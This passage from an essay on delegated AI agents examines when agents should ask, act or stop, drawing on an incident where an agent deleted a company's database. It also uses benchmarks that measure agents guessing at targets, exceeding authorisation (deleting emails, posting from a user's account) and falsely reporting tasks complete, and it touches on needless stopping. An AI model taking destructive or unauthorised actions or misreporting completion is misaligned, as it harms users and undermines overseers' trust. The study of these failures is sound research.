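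Asking Crane more carefully about his prohibitions might not have filled the last gap. He says he had no idea the token could delete anything, so he had no reason to forbid it. Asking "May I delete this staging volume?" might not have helped much either, because the agent would have passed its mistake on to a person who might have been too busy to check. The agent needed to find out what the volume contained before it could ask a useful question.

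Crane says that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disagrees, saying that tokens with narrower access existed but that Railway's process made it easy to create one with too much.

Crane first wrote that the deletion had also erased the backups, and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. In the meantime, customers arrived on a Saturday morning at car rental firms that used PocketOS's software, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

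Railway has since made deletions through this route reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website. Had this been in place, the same wrong guess would probably still have interrupted the service, but someone could have undone the deletion at once. This change is more dependable than another rule about guessing because it works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions.

### Unclear targets do the most harm

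Ji and colleagues built the UnderSpecBench benchmark to measure how often coding agents guess. Its 69 kinds of task come from DevOps, the work of building software and keeping it running, and include deleting an old branch of code and silencing an alert. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

Ji and colleagues wrote 32 versions of the request for each task, or 2,208 in all. The system the agent works on and the correct action stay the same, but the wording varies in three ways:

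- how clearly it states the intended action (four levels),
- how precisely it identifies the target (four levels), from a full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several things, and
- how far a mistake would spread (two levels), from a contained system to a shared or live one.

The agents could run commands without confirmation. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent had crossed a boundary, either by changing the wrong thing or by doing more than the task required.

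The range of 55.8 to 67.8 per cent mentioned earlier, from the paper's abstract, covers only runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, including those in which the agent asked a question or stopped, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 per cent. The table gives the shares for each combination of model and agent program (the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results).

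| Agent program and model | Acted correctly | Crossed a boundary | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent stopped after writing a plan or a report. It hardly ever refused outright.

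An unclear target was the most harmful fault. When the request named the target in full, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which the agent acted were entirely correct. With the vaguest descriptions, only 8.6 per cent were entirely correct, and the agent acted on a wrong target in 75.1 per cent, about as often as if it had chosen at random among four candidates.

Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct runs from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents can often work out what a loosely worded request means if only one target fits it. This lends some support to the fourth view when the target is certain. But if someone says "get rid of the old folder" and the shared drive has four old folders, the agent should ask which one.

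The risk of greater damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0 per cent when it described a shared or live one. Under the third view, an agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake would do more damage. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code did ask slightly more often in the riskier runs, at 47.1 per cent compared with 42.0 per cent in the others.

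This test may understate how much agents respond to danger. Only the wording changes, so an agent that inspects the system finds the same things in both versions. The requests that state the action less clearly also contain more signs of a live system. Agents acted on 58.5 per cent of the vaguest requests and 72.3 per cent of the clearest, and caution may explain part of the difference.

The type of task mattered much more. Agents exceeded the scope of the request in 59.8 per cent of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2 per cent on infrastructure tasks, compared with 14.4 to 37.6 per cent on other types of task. The riskier tasks involve shared mechanisms, so an agent trying to silence one alert may have to edit settings that control many others. The 77.2 per cent figure is rough, because the paper lists seven infrastructure tasks in one place but gives the total as three in another.

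The agent program also affected how often a model asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in Codex, OpenAI's program, and 10.5 per cent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask. However, the model crossed boundaries about equally often in both programs, and it acted correctly less often in Codex. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and silent stops, not wrong guesses.

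### Going further than the user authorised

An agent can also exceed its instructions without damaging anything. Suppose a user asks which emails they could delete, and the agent deletes a few promotional ones itself. The user loses nothing of value, but they asked for suggestions and would have expected to decide. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, a benchmark built to count such cases along with the harmful ones.

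Each task has a "contract" that specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that would go beyond it. In one task, the user wants the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix. If it also posts a reply from the user's account, it exceeds its authorisation, because the user only let it read the forum. The benchmark scores completion and authorisation separately, and the agent can always complete the task without exceeding its instructions.

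Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, then varied the setting, the possible harm or the source of temptation to bring the total to 286 tasks. Four recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across combinations of model, effort and program. It was almost the same as the overall rate, at 19.1 per cent, in runs where the agents completed the task.

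On average, more reasoning barely changed the rate, which was 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent. Neither change is likely to be due to chance.

The agents weren't clearly more careful when overstepping would do harm. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs when it would have caused direct harm and 20.8 per cent when it wouldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together with the weak response to danger in UnderSpecBench, this suggests an agent can't be relied on to switch from the fourth view to the fifth by itself when the stakes rise.

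Some of the tasks test the gaps and contradictions from earlier sections. In tasks with a vague scope, the instruction states an outcome but not how far the agent may go or when it should stop. In tasks with conflicting authorisations, the user's standing settings require one thing and the current instruction another. Zhang and colleagues' comparison combines both kinds with other ordinary pressures, such as a tempting item next to the one the user asked about, so it doesn't show which kind is worse. Across 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6 per cent when someone had planted a malicious instruction, so defences against attackers would miss much of the problem.

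Agents also tended to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations, and 24.3 per cent of these sets of three runs contained at least one overstep. If every run had an independent 19.2 per cent chance of overstepping, about 47 per cent of the sets would contain one. So unless these 30 tasks had an unusually low overstep rate, running an agent a second time is a poor check on its first attempt.

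### Does asking keep an agent within its limits?

In AuthorizationBench, agents could ask a simulated user questions, and they did so before finishing the task in 31.8 per cent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs and 21.6 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, its reasoning effort, the agent program and the subject of the task.

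This association doesn't prove that asking prevented the oversteps, because the agents chose when to ask. In some tasks, the unclear point may be easy to notice, making an agent more likely to ask about it and less likely to overstep even without an answer. The adjustment accounts for broad subjects, such as travel or finance, but not for differences between individual tasks. Comparing runs of the same task in which the agent did and didn't ask would account for some of these differences.

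The timing of the questions is also a problem. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked something and overstepped, the agent asked its first question after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. If only questions asked before any overstep counted, about 5 per cent of the runs with a question would include an overstep, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. But that comparison would exaggerate the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps on its first move cannot ask beforehand.

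Asking more often did not consistently reduce overstepping. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 51 per cent of runs, up from 36 per cent, and overstepped less. Claude Sonnet 5 also asked in 51 per cent of runs, up from 40 per cent, but overstepped more. Frequent questions don't help if they are about the wrong things.

Even if asking questions did prevent the oversteps, it would probably help less with real users. The simulated user had a list of forbidden actions and refused any that the agent proposed. Real users may not have thought about the limit, and many approve requests out of habit. Ji and colleagues write that, according to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real users before anyone concludes from the association that asking helps.

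A randomised experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could run the same tasks with the same models and let the agent contact the user in a randomly chosen subset of runs. To separate the effect of stopping to ask from the effect of the answer, they could have the user in some of those runs reply only "I'm busy, use your judgment."

### How often this would happen in ordinary work

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. That would be true only if the user's tasks were like those in the benchmark. The benchmark's original 44 cases are publicly reported incidents in which an agent overstepped, and most of the others are variations on these. Many ordinary requests give an agent little opportunity to overstep. If one request in 50 resembled the benchmark's tasks, and agents never overstepped on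 the others, the overall rate would be about 0.4 per cent, or about one overstep every 13 days for someone who delegated 20 tasks a day.

UnderSpecBench has a similar bias, because three quarters of its requests leave the target at least partly unclear. If nine requests in ten named the target in full and the tenth was as vague as possible, agents would cross a boundary in about 37 per cent of the runs in which they acted, based on the benchmark's averages. That rate is below the published range but still high, partly because many of the requests that name the target are vague about the action.

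In other respects, the benchmarks may understate the problem. AuthorizationBench counts only the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so it misses any other oversteps. It also stops each run after about five minutes or 35 turns, whereas an agent that works all night has more chances to overstep. More capable models might do better than the three in UnderSpecBench, two of which are small, but the newer models in AuthorizationBench still overstepped.

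Neither benchmark measures excessive caution well. AuthorizationBench doesn't score whether a question was necessary. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 took no action in about 35 per cent of the runs in which the request named its target in full, but some of those requests were vague in other ways, so stopping may have been sensible. Each task includes one request with a clear action, a named target and little potential for damage. An agent that stops there is too cautious, but Ji and colleagues average the results for those requests with the results for less clear ones. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues described earlier is more informative because it also tested how often agents held back when nothing was wrong.

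Whether guessing is better than stopping depends on how much harm a mistake does. In a rough calculation, a correct action scores 1, crossing a boundary scores −L, and anything else scores 0. On UnderSpecBench, DeepSeek-v4, which rarely stops, then averages 0.368 − 0.463L. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, which stops about half the time, averages 0.214 − 0.270L. DeepSeek-v4 scores higher if L is below about 0.8. Above that, both averages are negative, so an agent that never did anything would score higher than either.

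Counting every question as 0 undervalues Haiku, though, because a user could answer the questions. If every question led to the correct action and answering took no effort, Haiku would act correctly in 65.9 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 38.5 per cent. Haiku would then be worth using as long as L was below about 2.4. Renaming a folder that is easy to rename again might meet that condition, but deleting the only copy of the accounts would not, so neither agent should be allowed to do that on its own.

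## When should an agent stop if nobody said when?

Suppose the person responsible for the shared drive drops the Finance rule and says the agent may delete the folder shared with the other team. The agent may now delete 240 GB in total, and it has already deleted 200. No rule protects the remaining 40 GB, and the person asked for space, but the agent can't tell from what they said whether to continue.

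Another prohibition wouldn't necessarily help, because an agent can usually check a prohibition against one action at a time, whereas a stopping condition often depends on the state of the whole job. People probably leave the end unstated because they expect to recognise it. Someone who asks a colleague to clear out old files can look in after an hour and say "that'll do", but an agent may have deleted everything on its list before anyone looks.

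### Enough, or as much as possible

A goal may need to be reached once or maintained, and the person may want enough of something or as much as possible, so "free 200 GB" can mean four different things.

| What the person means | What the agent does once 200 GB is free | When the work ends |
|---|---|---|
| Free 200 GB, once | Keeps the other 40 GB | At once |
| Free as much as you can, once | Deletes the other 40 GB | When nothing else may go |
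| Keep at least 200 GB free | Waits, and deletes more whenever free space drops below 200 GB | When somebody withdraws the instruction |
| Keep as much free as you can | Deletes the other 40 GB, then more files as they become old enough | When somebody withdraws the instruction |

The agent does the same work under all four meanings until it reaches 200 GB, so it learns nothing from that work about which meaning is right.

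Treating the goal as a condition to maintain also changes which files the prohibitions protect. If the drive fills up by 5 GB a week, the spare 40 GB will last eight weeks. After that, the agent will start deleting files that were too recent to delete when the person gave the instruction but are now more than a year old. It would still be obeying the rule about recent files, but someone who had one clear-out in mind may never have meant to give those files up.

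"As much as possible" has no obvious end even for a single clear-out. After deleting every old file, the agent could look for duplicates and then compress photographs, saving less space with each hour of work. Somebody has to decide how much effort the last gigabyte is worth. (Deciding when to stop gathering information is a similar problem, and Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, train models for it on pairs of nearly identical conversations, only one of which contains enough to go on.)

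### When a committed agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, gave a formal account of commitment that rests on when an agent can drop a goal. In their logic, an agent has a persistent goal if:

- it believes the goal is not yet true,
- it has chosen to make the goal true later, and
- it will not give up that choice until it believes either that the goal is true or that it can never be true.

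In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) call an agent "fanatically" committed if it can drop a goal only in those two cases. An agent with a "relativized" commitment may also drop the goal when its reason for adopting the goal no longer holds, for example because the larger plan has fallen through.

Each reason to stop depends on something the person may not have said. To know that it has achieved the goal, the agent has to know what counts as achieving it. Besides the ambiguity in "free 200 GB" mentioned earlier, the person may need the space to still be free on Friday. The agent would learn most of this by asking, "How will you check that it's done?"

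Whether a goal is impossible depends on what the agent may try. Under the person's original instructions, the agent could delete at most 90 GB, so a fanatically committed agent would drop the goal of freeing 200 GB. The definition of fanatical commitment doesn't settle whether the agent should delete the 90 GB anyway. If the person needs room for a single 200 GB video archive, the agent would destroy files without making enough space. It should therefore ask, "If I can't reach 200 GB, do you want whatever I can free, or nothing?"

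The third way out requires the agent to know why the person wants the space. If the video archive goes to another drive when the agent has deleted only 120 GB, the agent should stop there, but it can do so only if somebody has told it about the archive. "What do you need the space for?" may be the most useful of the three questions, because the answer often settles the other two. If the person needs room for one archive of known size, the agent should clear a set amount of space once, whereas if "the drive keeps filling up", it should keep enough space free over time.

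Goldman and Lang (1993), in *Intentions in Time*, object that the account covers only goals that are not yet true and that the agent will achieve at some indefinite later time. It can't express a deadline, and it implies that the owner of a baseball club that has just won the pennant couldn't intend to win it again next year. Similarly, "keep 200 GB free" wouldn't count as a goal on a day when 200 GB was already free. Goldman and Lang fix this by letting a goal specify when it has to hold. They also require every goal to end eventually, which would be a good rule for standing instructions to agents because somebody would have to say how each instruction ends.

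They also point out that Cohen and Levesque's definition doesn't require the agent to do anything. A helper who waited while you did the job would satisfy it. The definition limits when an agent may give up, but someone still has to say how hard it should try first.

### How agent programs decide

The first two ways out depend on what the agent believes, and that belief can be false. In many agent programs, nothing else checks it. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 widely used frameworks, the software packages developers use to build agents. In 13, the agent normally stops on a signal that the model itself generates. In three, the framework decides from its own records or a counter. The documentation for the last one didn't make clear how it decides. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for variety, not at random, so 13 in 17 is not an estimate for all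 agents.

A model may signal that it has finished with a fixed phrase, a call to a "finish" tool, or a reply that doesn't use any tool. The last is a poor signal for an agent that asks questions. In OpenHands, a coding agent that Wang and colleagues examined separately, a text reply with no tool call marks the run as "finished", even though the program has another status for a run that is stuck. So an agent that paused to ask "Should I delete the other 40 GB?" could be recorded as having completed the job.

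Some frameworks also limit the number of steps an agent can take, to 20 by default in one case and 5 in another. A limit keeps a confused agent from running indefinitely, but it doesn't depend on the task, so it could stop the agent when it has moved only half the files in a folder.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models can track their progress through simulated customer-service tasks for a phone company. The model had to end each message to the customer with a label for the current stage of the work, and a program compared that label with the actual state of the simulation. The table shows how often the labels were right.

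| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 100% | 100% | 48% |

(For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, these figures ignore extra formatting around the replies. Under the strict rules, every one of Astra's labels failed.)

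Among the five models that did worst partway through, most wrong labels at that point were for a stage the task had already passed, but 10 to 18 per cent marked the task complete too early. The newest models make a different mistake. GPT-6 Astra recognised fewer than half of the finished tasks, and its wrong labels after completion were all for earlier stages. It may have been waiting for the customer to confirm. Excluding tasks that ended with a transfer to a human, it never reported completion in the 42 cases where the customer had not yet written anything like "it works now". Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern doesn't prove the cause.

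Waiting for confirmation is sensible when the customer's satisfaction is the test of success. It could be harmful on the shared drive if the program kept sending the agent back to delete more files until the agent reported that it was done.

Models can also be led to report completion too soon. In a separate test with nine models, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the next step needed and assigned that step to another system. False reports that the task was complete rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent. Some of these reports may have referred only to the model's own part of the task. An agent that has moved 200 GB to a recycle bin that another system empties at midnight could likewise report completion while the drive is still full.

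Wang and colleagues advise checking a model's report against independent records wherever they exist. This is easy for the drive, because a program can measure its free space.

### Stopping only with evidence

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, turns this kind of check into a requirement. The agent may report completion only if it submits a certificate that an ordinary program, with no language model in it, can verify. The method, evidence-carrying termination, uses three records:

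- a contract, written before the run, which lists what a finished answer must contain and what evidence counts (unlike the authorisation contracts described earlier, which list actions that would go too far),
- a ledger of the agent's tool calls and their results, and
- the certificate, which ties each claim in the answer to entries in the ledger.

For the shared drive, the certificate might state that free space rose by 200 GB, cite two measurements, and give subtraction as the method. The program checks that both measurements are in the ledger, that they succeeded, and that they are for the right drive and dates. Then it repeats the subtraction. If anything is missing or doesn't match, it tells the agent to continue and gives the reason.

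Liu first tested the certificate method on 288 unfinished or faulty pieces of work, such as an answer with a part missing or evidence about the wrong item, and it never let the agent stop. An existing program for judging completion accepted 252 of them, and a language model that read the whole record accepted 56. The language model also rejected half of the 36 sound answers, while the certificate method accepted them all. But Liu designed the faults around the requirements that the method checks, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks.

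The second test, in which agents could go on working, is more informative. In 66 runs that began with the task incomplete, agents using certificates never stopped without adequate support, while the existing program with its usual recovery step did so 40 times. Agents using certificates also completed slightly more tasks properly, 97 of 132 compared with 92. Certificates added about 0.9 turns and a quarter of a US cent to each run. All the tasks were synthetic look-ups and calculations, and the 66 runs came from only 22 tasks, so failures could well appear in ordinary office work.

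Liu acknowledges that a contract can omit a relevant requirement, in which case the certificate shows only that the agent has met the rest. If the contract for the drive requires only "at least 200 GB free", an agent that has deleted 240 GB gets the same approval as one that has deleted 200. The person therefore has to decide where the task ends before the work begins. The agent could help by drafting the contract from the answers to the three questions above, but the person should approve it, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it afterwards, because it could then remove any requirement it had failed to meet.

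The certificate also determines only when an agent may stop, not when it must. If the goal is impossible, as it was under the original instructions for the drive, no valid certificate exists and the program will return "continue" forever. Liu leaves that case to a separate rule for stuck agents. None of the checks covers whether anybody still wants the result.

### Too early or too late

Both mistakes are common. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed 1,642 records from seven systems in which several models divide up a task and exchange messages. Of the 14 kinds of failure they counted, not recognising the conditions for ending accounted for 12.4 per cent and ending too soon for 6.2 per cent. These appear to be percentages of the failures, not of the runs, because the shares for all 14 kinds add up to about 100. The models are old by now, and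 the figures don't measure how much harm each mistake did.

The six views mostly favour stopping once the drive has 200 GB free, though for different reasons. Under the restrictive rule, the person permitted deletions to free 200 GB, so the permission ends when that much is free. An agent that relies on defaults would also stop, because people who name a figure usually mean that it is enough. A request to "clear some space" would give that agent much less information about when to stop. If the person has never considered how much is enough, the agent can stop and help them decide: "You have 200 GB free, which should last about nine months. Another 40 GB of old files could go."

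A noise model helps when the agent is just short of the target. Someone who says "200" may well mean "about 200", so an agent that has freed 198 GB shouldn't delete a doubtful folder to get the last two. A solver that looks for contradictions doesn't help decide when to stop, because deleting 200 GB and deleting 240 GB both satisfy "at least 200". An agent that weighs the value of each question can wait until it nears the target to ask where to stop, since the answer changes nothing before then. It should ask earlier if the person is about to leave for the weekend.

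A short calculation shows why stopping early is usually safer. Let q be the chance that the person doesn't want any more files deleted, L the loss if the agent deletes more anyway, G the gain from deleting more if the person does want the space, and c the burden of asking the person, including the delay.

expected result of carrying on = (1 − q)G − qL

expected result of stopping to ask = (1 − q)G − c

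If the answer is reliable and the extra space is worth as much tomorrow as today, the agent should stop whenever qL is greater than c, however large G is. Even with a 90 per cent chance that more deletion is welcome, it should stop if a wrong deletion would be more than ten times as bad for the person as being asked the question. That will usually be true of files nobody can restore, but seldom of files the agent has only moved.

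The calculation assumes that nothing gets worse while the agent waits. An agent that stops halfway through moving a folder may leave people unable to find their files, so it should first finish the move or reverse it. Deciding when to stop is harder when the agent has to maintain a condition. If it stops looking after the drive on a Friday, the drive may be full by Monday, and a pump controller that stops while the water is rising could flood the mine. In such cases, the agent should carry on with whatever it can undo, such as moving old files to other storage, and tell the person it will need a decision before it deletes anything more.
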